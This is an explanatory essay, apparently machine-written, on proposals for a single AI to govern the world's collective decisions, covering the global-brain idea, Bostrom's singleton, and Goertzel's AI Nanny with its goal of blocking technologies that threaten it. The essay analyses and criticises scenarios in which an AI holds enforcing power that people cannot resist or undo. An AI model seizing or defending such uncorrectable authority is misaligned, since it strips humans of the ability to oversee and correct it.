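# Global Government by AI: The Proposal for a "Global Brain" That Would Correct Human Bias in Collective Decisions

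## What the proposal is and where it came from

Global government by AI is a proposal to let a single advanced artificial intelligence make, or strongly guide, humanity's collective decisions, such as how fast to cut emissions or which weapons to ban. Supporters argue that leaders and voters are biased, because they consistently give too much weight to their own country or the next election. They add that institutions are slow, and that nearly two hundred states want different things and can block one another. A machine that took in far more information than any cabinet, and had no office to keep, might do better. The central AI is also called a "global brain", although for most of its history that phrase meant nearly the opposite.

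Ahead of the World Economic Forum's 2017 meeting in Davos, Sebastian Buckup, who worked for the Forum, described the "moral machine" in *Who makes the better leader*. This imaginary computer, the centrepiece of a design exhibition, would run businesses and whole cities on its own. The exhibit reflected a serious concern about how people make collective decisions. Britain had just voted to leave the European Union, and a day later "what is the EU" became the top search term on Google. Buckup conceded that government by machine is a disconcerting prospect, but asked whether government by humans is any less worrying. He still ended by warning readers not to hand their moral judgement to impressive technology.

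### Three choices inside the proposal

"Let the AI decide" can mean very different things, and some of the disagreement arises because people picture different versions. For example, a global carbon price, a charge on every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, requires someone to set the price and someone to collect the money.

The most important choice is how much power people hand over. An AI that advises would estimate how each possible carbon price would affect temperatures, jobs and fuel bills, and might recommend one. Governments would then bargain as they do now, and could ignore it. An AI that decides would set the price itself, under a treaty that bound states to adopt it. Finance ministries would still collect the charge, and if one refused, other governments would have to respond. An AI that enforces would also measure emissions using satellites and factory sensors, take the charge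 directly from company accounts, and block the payments of any firm or country that cheated. A parliament that dislikes the price can reject an advisory system's recommendation, but it has to break a treaty to escape a deciding system. It may have no way to resist an enforcing system, because that system does not depend on any official's cooperation.

Over some years, a model's advice can in effect become the decision. Suppose ministers cannot follow the model's reasoning, but every newspaper prints the number it recommends. A minister who picks another number has to explain why, and few will want to.

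A national AI could set a carbon price for Brazil alone, and Brazilians could watch how their neighbours fared and change course. But carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and a steelmaker could avoid a national price by moving to a country without one. A world price would cover emissions everywhere, so moving would not avoid it. The system would also have to judge how much an Indian farmer and a German commuter should each pay, though no common electorate exists to decide this.

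It is also not certain that anyone would get to choose between national and global reach. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) grows into a world government. Forethought tentatively concludes that, if this is a real possibility, it is better for a government to lead the project than a company, since nobody designed or tested corporate governance to hold political power.

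Finally, the work could go to one system or to many. A single system would produce one price, along with any errors behind it. Using several systems from different countries, trained on different data, would produce a range of prices. If one recommended 40 dollars a tonne and another 200, negotiators would learn that the answer depends on something the models treat differently, such as how much weight to give losses to people not yet born. But they would then have to bargain over the price, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

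In its full form, the proposal is for a single AI that makes or enforces decisions for the whole world. An objection to this may not apply to a panel of national models that only give advice. Likewise, evidence that AI gives good advice is not yet evidence for letting one AI make decisions for everyone.

### From a world encyclopaedia to a world planner

The term "global brain" originally referred to a system that nobody runs. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen uses it for the network that the world's people form together with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. He says this network solves problems, learns and makes decisions, yet "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system". Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, sorts the forerunners of the idea into three strands.

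The oldest, organicism, treats society as a living body, with railways for arteries and factories for a digestive system. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out the comparison at length in the late nineteenth century, but he observed that consciousness, which sits in one small part of a higher animal's body, is spread through all the members of a society. A central AI would be the organ that Spencer thought a society could not have. The metaphor has also been used for political ends. Heylighen notes that the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands must not rise against the other organs.

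Encyclopedism, the second strand, seeks a universal store of knowledge. By 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, had imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a passage on a screen from an armchair. In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1937) called for a permanent world encyclopaedia to replace those of the past, which had served only "a cultivated minority". A large staff would continuously update its index. In a talk quoted by the literary website The Marginalian (2022), Wells also used the image of a brain, foreseeing "a sort of cerebrum for humanity" that would give the whole human race a memory and a perception of current reality.

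A global brain that can remember and perceive does not necessarily govern. Wells suggested keeping full copies of his cerebrum in several places, including Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, as insurance against disaster. But he also had political hopes for it. He thought that people who knew the same things would come to agree, so he expected a shared stock of knowledge to give them a common purpose, resolve their conflicts and unite them. In the present proposal, a central AI would work out the answer whether or not people agreed.

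The third strand, emergentism, expects a higher mind to arise from the connections between people. Its best-known author is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. The Vatican suppressed his main works, which were published only after his death in 1955. Teilhard held that evolution increases complexity and, with it, consciousness. In his account, the biosphere is followed by the "noosphere", a worldwide web of thought that wraps the earth in "a single thinking envelope". Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, put this into plainer language in 1982 and coined the phrase "global brain". Some followers argued that a new level of organisation was due because a brain has ten billion neurons and the earth would soon have ten billion people. Heylighen dismisses this argument. The usual estimate for the brain is nearer a hundred billion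 neurons, and a count does not explain how or why a mind would emerge.

Heylighen's own version replaces the mysticism with a mechanism. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would let the World Wide Web learn from its users. When many people follow the same chain of links, the algorithms strengthen those links and eventually replace the chain with a single direct link, much as a brain strengthens the synapses it uses often. Over time, the links lead people more directly to what they want to know, without an editor or planner choosing them. Heylighen thinks this kind of distributed intelligence offers a way to tackle problems that older approaches have failed to solve. Because it works without a planner, his work is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants one.

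The phrase "global brain" came to describe an AI planner partly through people and partly because technology changed what it could refer to. In 1996 Heylighen founded the Global Brain Group with Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was already writing algorithms for an intelligent computer system on a global scale. Goertzel later suggested an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over humanity. Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, lays out an argument in which AI keeps improving until some systems far exceed people in at least some respects. One or more of these systems gains an integrated presence across the internet, tied in with the leading apps and search engines. People connect to it through phones, wearable computers or implants, sending and receiving signals, and so become parts of a global brain.

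The philosopher Susan Schneider's example is "a global Google brain". She thinks the middle step is hard to verify today but likely within five to ten years. Her global brain is still a sprawling adaptive system that people might lose control of, but it now has a core and possibly an owner, and people are nodes in it. It differs from the proposal only in lacking a mandate to govern.

### Multivac

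Isaac Asimov had long before imagined a computer with the authority to govern. In his 1958 story *All the Troubles of the World*, Multivac fills Washington, D.C. to the suburbs and has a branch in every city and town on Earth. Large numbers of civil servants feed it data, and many others interpret its answers. It directs the world's economy, assists its science and holds all the known facts about each person. Multivac combines Otlet's register of everything and Wells's planetary memory with the power to act on what they contain.

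Asimov's Multivac stories differ in how much power people have given the machine. In "Franchise" (1955) it has made American elections obsolete. It cannot make value judgements, so it puts questions to one "representative voter" and calculates the rest. As Buckup recounts, Asimov had in mind the 1952 election, when a computer called Univac forecast a landslide for Eisenhower although the polls pointed to a close race. Its engineers distrusted the forecast and held it back until ordinary counting confirmed it. The later stories are darker. In "All the Troubles of the World" Multivac, worn out by humanity's problems, arranges its own destruction, and in a 1975 story a man sets out to destroy it because people have come to resent its kindly rule. Both supporters and critics of government by AI have since drawn on Multivac.

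### Five terms

Political theory has no single word for a government by Multivac, but several words fit parts of it. Technocracy is government by technical experts, who justify their power by their knowledge and not by election. A central bank, where unelected economists set the interest rate, is a small technocracy inside a democracy. Epistocracy distributes political power according to knowledge or competence, for example by limiting the vote to citizens who pass a test on public affairs. In an algocracy, algorithms make public decisions, or shape them so narrowly that officials have little left to decide. Britain briefly experienced this in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams and a statistical formula set the grades, until protests made the government withdraw them. The central AI would be an algocracy on a world scale, and its defenders use the same justification as technocracy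 and epistocracy, that it should rule because it knows more.

The word singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might too, so a singleton need not involve AI. It need not impose uniformity either, since it could leave its inhabitants as free to pursue their own aims as a liberal state does. A central AI that only recommended a carbon price would not be a singleton, because it would have no supremacy to defend, but one that collected the charge and could not be stopped would be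 close to becoming one.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, including social skills. An example would be a single system that outdid the best physicists, economists and diplomats at their own work. A chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is, because it only plays chess. Schneider distinguished the language models of early 2025 from superintelligence by calling them "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things but sometimes invent facts or flatter the user. She also pointed out that AI could become superintelligent without first passing through a human-like stage, so nobody should wait for that stage as a warning.

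### How near it is, and who disagrees

As of December 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for making these systems do what their developers intend are still imperfect, and no AI holds authority over the world's collective decisions, although Albania gave one the title of minister in 2025. A government could get an AI's advice on a carbon price today, but it would be harder to judge whether the advice was good, because a computer can't check a carbon price the way it can check a mathematical proof line by line.

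There are four main positions on the proposal. Some people think AI would make better political decisions than people do, and that this is reason enough to use it. Others go further and would give one AI authority over the whole world, because rival states cannot solve certain problems, such as arms races, however well each is advised. A third group denies that superior intelligence gives anyone a right to rule, even if the results are excellent. A fourth objects to having a single decision-maker and wants many, who can notice and correct each other's mistakes.

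They disagree partly over the evidence on whether AI predicts and judges better than people in political affairs, and whether its errors are less lopsided than theirs. Even if it did better, they would still disagree about whether humanity shares a goal that anyone can write down precisely enough for a machine to pursue. They would also disagree about who would run the system, whether it would keep to its mandate, and whether people could still undo the mistake if it did not.

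## The argument that AI would make better political decisions than people

People who want AI to play a larger part in government usually begin with the weaknesses of politicians. Eagleman (2026), in *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, asked whether your grandchildren will ever vote for a human president, who comes with a party and human failings. But politicians could have many failings without anyone having a duty to bring in a machine. To get to a duty, the argument needs a claim about what governments owe the people they govern:

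1. A government wrongs people if it decides something important incompetently or in bad faith and then forces the decision on them.
2. Political leaders therefore owe citizens the best method of deciding that is reasonably available, and not only their best efforts.
3. Human judgement in politics often goes wrong, in ways that people find hard to notice in themselves.
4. An AI system that was both accurate and ethically sound would judge political questions better.
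5. So if such a system existed, leaders would have a duty to consult it.

The opening premise comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote about voters and did not mention AI. Fiona McEvoy, who writes on the ethics of AI, built the rest of the argument in *Political Machines* (2019).

### From competent juries to competent governments

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. One ignores the trial, another relies on a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Each jury later admits how it decided. Brennan thinks that the state may not enforce such verdicts and that the defendant has no duty to accept them. He generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly,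 if the body that decided was incompetent or morally unreasonable. The same applies if a generally competent body made that particular decision incompetently or unreasonably.

Governments, like juries, make decisions that people cannot opt out of and that can ruin lives. A central bank's bad monetary policy can help turn a recession into a depression, and military leaders who exaggerate intelligence reports can start a war. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges, ministers and voters, and he thinks voters should have to show some political competence before they vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* replies that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent result, and places more of the responsibility on political parties to offer sound choices. The argument for AI needs only the principle, so its supporters don't have to take a side on restricting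 the vote.

The principle concerns how people reach a decision, whether or not the decision turns out to be right. Brennan describes a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor reads in alphabet soup tossed into burning fat. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug happens to be the right one. Similarly, a jury that reasoned badly in one case cannot excuse itself by citing its good work in all the others. This is a problem for supporters of AI, who mostly cite average accuracy. A system with a better record than any cabinet could still base one decision on a fact it had invented, and the people affected could then make the same complaint as the defendant.

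### McEvoy's duty to consult

Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard of competence, which a government can meet without using the best method available. Similarly, a patient has no complaint against a competent surgeon just because a better one works in another city. McEvoy needs a stronger duty, which she suggests could come from the implicit promise officials make when they take up their posts or from a general obligation on governments to promote the greater good. She adds that leaders need not spend unreasonable time or money seeking perfection, and that an exceptional reason can override the duty.

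These limits make the duty more plausible. Suppose the hospital already owns a scanner that finds tumours the surgeon would miss, and a scan takes five minutes. The patient would then have a complaint if the surgeon didn't use it. Consulting an AI might take a government just as little effort, so a duty to consult one is much easier to defend than a duty to obey it.

McEvoy's evidence against human judgement comes mainly from psychology, but some of her examples are large public mistakes. A study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small, and the Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools, sometimes by splitting up existing ones. But small schools were also common among the worst, because a few strong or weak pupils can move a small school's average a long way. Another example is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In the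 late 1980s, reports that huge doses of it had given rodents tumours set off a public panic in the United States. Meryl Streep testified before Congress, the manufacturer withdrew the product and regulators banned it. Later research suggested that the risk to people was very small.

Experience does not necessarily correct such errors. McEvoy draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held different views of intuition but agreed that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had long practice in it. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. A finance minister may face one banking crisis in a career, and the next minister's crisis will be different.

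Machines also have difficulty with an irregular world. Van der Wal, in *Could robots do better than our current leaders?*, expects AI to be much less useful where information is contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden, as it is in most diplomacy. McEvoy cites a half-joking *Wired* article by Joshua Davis that imagines an AI president in 2003 reading decades of reports on Saddam Hussein and concluding that invading Iraq was a bad idea. Davis's machine also reads the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which was wrong. A machine might not have exaggerated that intelligence under pressure, but it could still have treated it as accurate.

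McEvoy can reply that the AI only has to do better than people. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, make the same comparison, treating human decision-making as another algorithm with its own faults. They want officials to check, case by case, that a task suits machine learning and that the machine would demonstrably improve on current practice. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms remove noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, although they can also reproduce discrimination in their data. McEvoy's argument doesn't settle how far AI outperforms people in politics, which has to be tested through forecasting contests and experiments.

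McEvoy claims less than her title might suggest. She argues that leaders would have a duty to use AI advice only once an ethically sound system exists, because AI could otherwise spread prejudice while looking objective. Until that problem is solved, governments may experiment with AI advice if they watch for bias, but are not obliged to. The duty would only require leaders to consult the system, take its suggestions seriously and use them to re-examine their own opinions. McEvoy says she is not arguing, "at this stage at least", for AI to take over government.

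The condition that the AI be ethical is hard to meet. A socialist and a libertarian could agree that leaders should consult an ethical AI but never agree that a particular system was ethical, because they disagree about what taxes are for. Someone would have to certify the system, and choosing the certifier would be as political as the decisions the AI was meant to improve.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities on what to believe, but thinks users should treat their output as one reason among others rather than a replacement for their own judgement. On this view, a health minister with good local evidence of an outbreak would still consider that evidence even if the model forecast no outbreak. This is close to what McEvoy asks of politicians, and it assumes that they can understand the issue well enough to weigh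 the advice.

### Too complex for human minds

Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, doubts that people can handle all the information that political decisions require. A person can take in only so much, a limit that Atreides calls cognitive bandwidth. Beyond that limit, people simplify, as many do even with a ten-page research paper, and rely on mental shortcuts that bias them in predictable ways. The United States tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. Few legislators can read all of that closely, so in practice they rely on someone else's summary when they vote.

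Atreides does not expect the usual remedies to help. Specialists know more about increasingly narrow fields, and problems grow in the gaps between those fields. Consultants have the same mental limits as the officials who hire them, and may care mainly about the fee. Rules against bias add complexity, which pushes people back towards mental shortcuts. Corruption thrives on the inefficiency, and lobbyists, whom he compares to parasites, influence policy to suit their clients. He argues that an artificial general intelligence could scale up its own mind to fit the problem. For example, it could examine an entire tax code at once and find the loopholes before a company's lawyers did.

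Overload explains some bad policy, but one of Atreides's main examples suggests a different cause. In a 1922 agreement, states in the American South-West allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, more than it carries on average. Finding the error did not require superhuman intelligence. E. C. LaRue, a government hydrologist, warned in the 1920s that the river was smaller than the negotiators assumed, but a high estimate made it easier to give every state a share. A more intelligent adviser would have given the same warning, and the states would have had the same reason to ignore it.

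Atreides also requires the adviser to be an artificial general intelligence, a term he reserves for systems with consciousness, emotions and free will. He holds that ordinary AI, including language models, cannot remove bias because it works by probability and does not understand anything. A government could not simply buy the kind of system he describes. He says his own laboratory is preparing such systems, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, and the paper does not report a trial of one against human policymakers. But his argument does not depend on consciousness, since a system that reliably cross-checked 4,334 pages would relieve the overload even if it were not conscious.

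His account also creates a difficulty for McEvoy. Ministers who cannot understand the tariff schedule may not understand an AI's reasons for rewriting it either, so they could end up obeying the AI instead of just consulting it, as with the recommended carbon price.

### A ruler without a career

Some bad decisions come from people who understand the issue well. Arandjelovic (2021), in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, complains that politics has become a career, so politicians are always fighting to keep their jobs and cannot risk telling voters uncomfortable truths. A Czech opinion column, Lidovky.cz's *Politici a soudci, na záda vám dýchá umělá inteligence*, points out that an AI has no wish for re-election and no friends or relatives to place in well-paid seats on supervisory boards. It also has no party donors to repay. The columnist offers this as an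 intellectual game and does not want to replace politicians.

Albania's government made the same claim in earnest in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (The New Daily, 2025) reports Rama's announcement that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would be entirely free of corruption. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, which the government developed with Microsoft's help. Diella's avatar gave a speech to parliament that included the line "I have no personal ambition or interests either" (Fortune, 2025). The new cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, in a vote that the opposition boycotted. The opposition feared that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

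A construction firm that wants a road contract could not bribe an AI, but it could pay the official who writes the tender criteria or the technician who maintains the model. The AI would then apply the corrupt criteria consistently. The claim that AI would prevent bribery is most convincing for narrow tasks with public rules, such as comparing sealed bids on price, because outsiders can repeat the comparison. It is weaker for drafting a law, where there are no bids to score and a small change of wording can be worth millions to someone.

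A politician's fear of losing office can also benefit voters. McEvoy counts concern for public approval among the things that distort political decisions, and a government that delays a necessary tax until after an election is an example. But the same concern can make a government repair a failing hospital. An AI with nothing to lose would not have this fear, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on the goals people gave it and how faithfully it pursued them.

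### From advice to authority

Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, asks why anyone would stop at advice if people had solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Wouldn't it be odd to keep flawed politicians in between? It would be less odd than the question suggests, because the step from consulting an AI to letting it decide needs at least three more premises:

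6. Leaders who only consulted the AI would still decide much worse than it would, because they would misunderstand its advice or reject it for bad reasons.
7. Better judgement, perhaps together with some form of consent, would give the AI the right to decide for other people.
8. The AI would go on pursuing the right goals once politicians could no longer overrule it, or people could still correct it if it did not.

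The Colorado River case is evidence that leaders waste good advice, but Brennan's principle does not support the claim about the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund accuses defenders of epistocracy of assuming that an expert is entitled to be the boss, even though a nutritionist who knows what you should eat may not force you to eat it. Brennan answers that he has never assumed this, and argues only that incompetent people should not hold power. He leaves open who should hold it, or whether anyone should, and describes competence as necessary but not sufficient for holding power.

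A defender of AI rule might argue by elimination that if every human government is incompetent and someone has to govern, only the AI is left. But this argument requires a standard of competence so high that no government in history has met it. Most people who think governments make serious mistakes do not think that every tax and traffic law has been unjust.

Even people with a low opinion of human politics often oppose letting AI make political decisions. Arandjelovic wants to replace democracy with a mixture of elected, expert and perhaps randomly chosen bodies, but firmly rejects letting current AI make legislative decisions. Slater, in *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, agrees that elections may favour the persuasive over the competent, but holds that important decisions need the authorisation of the people who must live under them. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental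 objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that judges better than any people, alone or together. He still rejects rule by AI, because it would leave people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally worthwhile together.

### From one country to the world

An AI that governed one country well would still not be the central AI of the full proposal. Extending its authority to everyone adds three further premises:

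9. Some problems need a single decision for the whole world, and governments with good national AI systems could not reach it by agreement.
10. The AI would judge as well for every country as for the ones whose data and values had shaped it.
11. One system would do this better than several.

Atreides's argument supports the need for AI at this scale. He thinks a moderately sized city is already too complex for human planners, and that complexity rises steeply in bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. But he proposes a varied group of AI systems rather than a single one. They would be built on different human philosophies and steeped in local cultures, and they would share what they learned and give policy advice "without directly making any governing decisions". He would introduce them in waves, perhaps to twenty countries at first, and he warns that a complete global monoculture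 would damage collective intelligence.

It is also less clear who owes humanity the duty in McEvoy's argument. A president of Brazil makes an implicit promise to Brazilians on taking office, but no official has made one to humanity. A duty to promote the greater good still extends to foreigners, however, and Brennan notes that democratic governments can take life, liberty and property from people who are not their citizens. If one country's careless climate policy helps to flood farms in another, the farmers can say that foreigners decided their future incompetently and gave them no way to refuse. Their complaint is a reason to want a better way of making such decisions, but they could make the same complaint about a world AI that decided carelessly, and they would have no other government to take it to.

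## The argument for giving one AI authority over the whole world

Some writers think the world would need one AI system with authority over all governments even if each government had an excellent AI adviser. They believe the worst dangers come from what states and small groups do to one another, and that better advice to each government would not remove those dangers.

### Why good national advice might not be enough

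Two rival states deciding whether to build a new weapon can face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If neither builds it, each might end up with 3 points on some scale of national well-being. If only one builds it, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Each state gains a point by building, whatever its rival does, so an accurate adviser in each capital will recommend building. Both states then end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. Smarter advisers would not help, because neither adviser has made a mistake.

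Shared resources create the same problem among many countries. A country that keeps burning coal gets all the savings but suffers only a small part of the extra warming. Bostrom's more distant example is a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources that everyone could have used. He also worries that one state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to seize enormous wealth. His main argument for a singleton, a world order with a single agency at the top, is that it could solve problems that independent states may never solve. In the weapons example, it would forbid both states from building the weapons, and each would get 3 points.

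This supports having some world authority, but a democratic world republic could also forbid the weapon. To justify giving the authority to an AI, supporters have to argue that human institutions could not do the job. They usually point to technologies that might let a few people do enormous harm.

### When small groups can do great harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, but the secret would have leaked or someone abroad would have rediscovered it. In a large population, a few people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. Humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,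 which are very hard to produce.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

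Bostrom sees two gaps in the world's defences. States cannot reliably stop every small group inside their borders, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He describes a "freedom tag" to show what closing the first gap might involve. Everyone would have to wear this necklace, which contains cameras and microphones. AI would sort the recordings and pass suspicious ones to human officers, who could send a drone or the police. At 140 dollars a person each year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused the system would endanger all the others, so he thinks some dangers would require strong global governance as well as surveillance.

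He does not recommend building all this. A despot could use the tags to prevent rebellion, and he does not judge overall whether the protection would be worth the danger. In his example, the AI only flags recordings, and people decide what to do. He thinks a dominant superpower or a strong multilateral institution could supply the global authority.

The philosopher Torres (2019) reached a more radical conclusion in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*. New technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are giving private groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars had proposed that states become a little "less liberal" and watch their citizens on a large scale. Torres objected that the same technologies also weaken states' ability to enforce the law, so they may not be able to do this watching. The only plausible escape Torres could see at the time was a "supersingleton",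 a world order run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, that gives a government its authority. The singularity is a predicted period when AI becomes so capable, so quickly, that nobody can foresee what follows.

Torres argues by elimination, so the argument is only as strong as the case against each alternative. Bostrom describes several cheaper measures for biotechnology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies. These could make attacks much rarer, though they would not stop every one. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that mass destruction is getting easier in the way Bostrom fears, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

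Timing is another difficulty, because a friendly superintelligence cannot prevent a disaster that happens before it is built. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that some of the major challenges of rapid AI progress will arrive before superintelligence that reliably pursues human goals. Torres concluded that researchers should prioritize making sure such an AI would benefit people, and that advice holds either way.

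### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel's proposal is the most detailed design for an AI with this kind of authority, and he meant it to be temporary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggested building a "mildly superhuman" system to protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to safely create something far more intelligent. He thought even this system might be as far above humans as humans are above apes.

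The Nanny would be connected to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical places. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would calculate which actions best served an explicit set of goals, which its makers would program in advance:

- It would have a strong inhibition against changing those goals.
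- It would have a similar inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.
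- It would strongly avoid any action whose result a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it was misinterpreting its goals.

The Nanny would therefore be an enforcing system, in the sense used for the carbon price. Goertzel compares it to a nanny who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But under the third goal, control would pass to a more intelligent AI, so people would not necessarily regain it. The protection for public opinion would not help a religious minority whose practices most people were happy to see banned, and it would rely on the Nanny itself to predict what the majority would oppose.

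Goertzel called the 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If people learned how to create a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime. If they had learned nothing useful after 200 years, they could restart the Nanny. A year later, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allowed for a Nanny that would either delay the singularity until people understood it better or prevent it for ever.

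His case for trying to build the Nanny has five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if people wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent extremely dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
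5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

Goertzel described the first four as likely but uncertain claims about the world, and the fifth as a value judgement. The fifth explains why the Nanny has a time limit, and it would conflict with the version that prevents the singularity for ever.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Goertzel argued that a system that hardly changes itself is easier to keep on course than one that repeatedly redesigns itself. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, report an objection by the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the same problems. If they are right, people would have to solve those problems before switching the Nanny on, so it could not give them more time to do so.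 Turchin and colleagues suggest that weaker versions might avoid this. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. This might be easier to control, but it could not abolish disease or settle disputes between states.

Goertzel called the idea odious. He imagined someone finding a fatal flaw just after launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake, and his only response was "Oops." He compared the idea to government, which he also found odious but necessary, and asked critics for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

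### How reliable the AI would have to be

Goertzel argued that the Nanny need not be perfectly safe, only better than the alternatives. The risk it would have to improve on could be large even if each actor is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 states and private groups each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The probability that none does so in a given year is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore about 9.5 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over ten.

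If a central AI cut each actor's chance tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk from all of them would fall to about 1 per cent. But the AI may also fail catastrophically, with yearly probability *f*. The probability of getting through a year without a catastrophe from either the AI or the actors is then (1 − *f*) × 0.990. This is higher than the 0.905 without the AI only if *f* is below about 8.6 per cent.

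A system with that much room for error sounds easy to build, but the limit depends heavily on how dangerous each actor is:

| Each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe | Yearly risk without the AI | Yearly risk from the actors with the AI | The AI's own yearly risk must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
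| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Experts have studied nuclear war for decades, yet Bostrom found that they disagree widely about its risk. One estimate based on near misses gave the United States and the Soviet Union less than an even chance of avoiding it, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had always been very low. It is harder still to estimate the chance that an unknown group will misuse a technology that does not yet exist.

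The other inputs are just as uncertain. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but a future biological weapon might be available to 50 groups or 50,000. Nobody has run such a system, so the tenfold cut is a guess, and there is no record from which to estimate how often the system would fail. The actors' chances may not be independent, since one published recipe could make many groups dangerous at once.

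The calculation also rests on the assumption that a failure of the AI would be no worse than any other catastrophe. Bostrom's case against a singleton suggests that it could be much worse. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, people can leave, rivals can overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would rule everywhere, so none of these checks would exist, and surveillance might keep it in power permanently. If a failure of the AI were five times as bad as another catastrophe, the limit of 8.6 per cent would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

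The longer an AI stays in office, the lower its yearly risk of failure must be. An AI with a 1 per cent yearly risk would easily pass the original test, but it would have an 87 per cent chance of failing during Goertzel's 200 years. Keeping that chance below 10 per cent would require a yearly risk of less than about 1 in 1,900. A defender could correctly answer that, without the AI, a world with a 9.5 per cent yearly risk would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe in that time, but this is a reason to make the AI's term as short as possible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making any new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep later choices open.

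### Treaties as the main alternative

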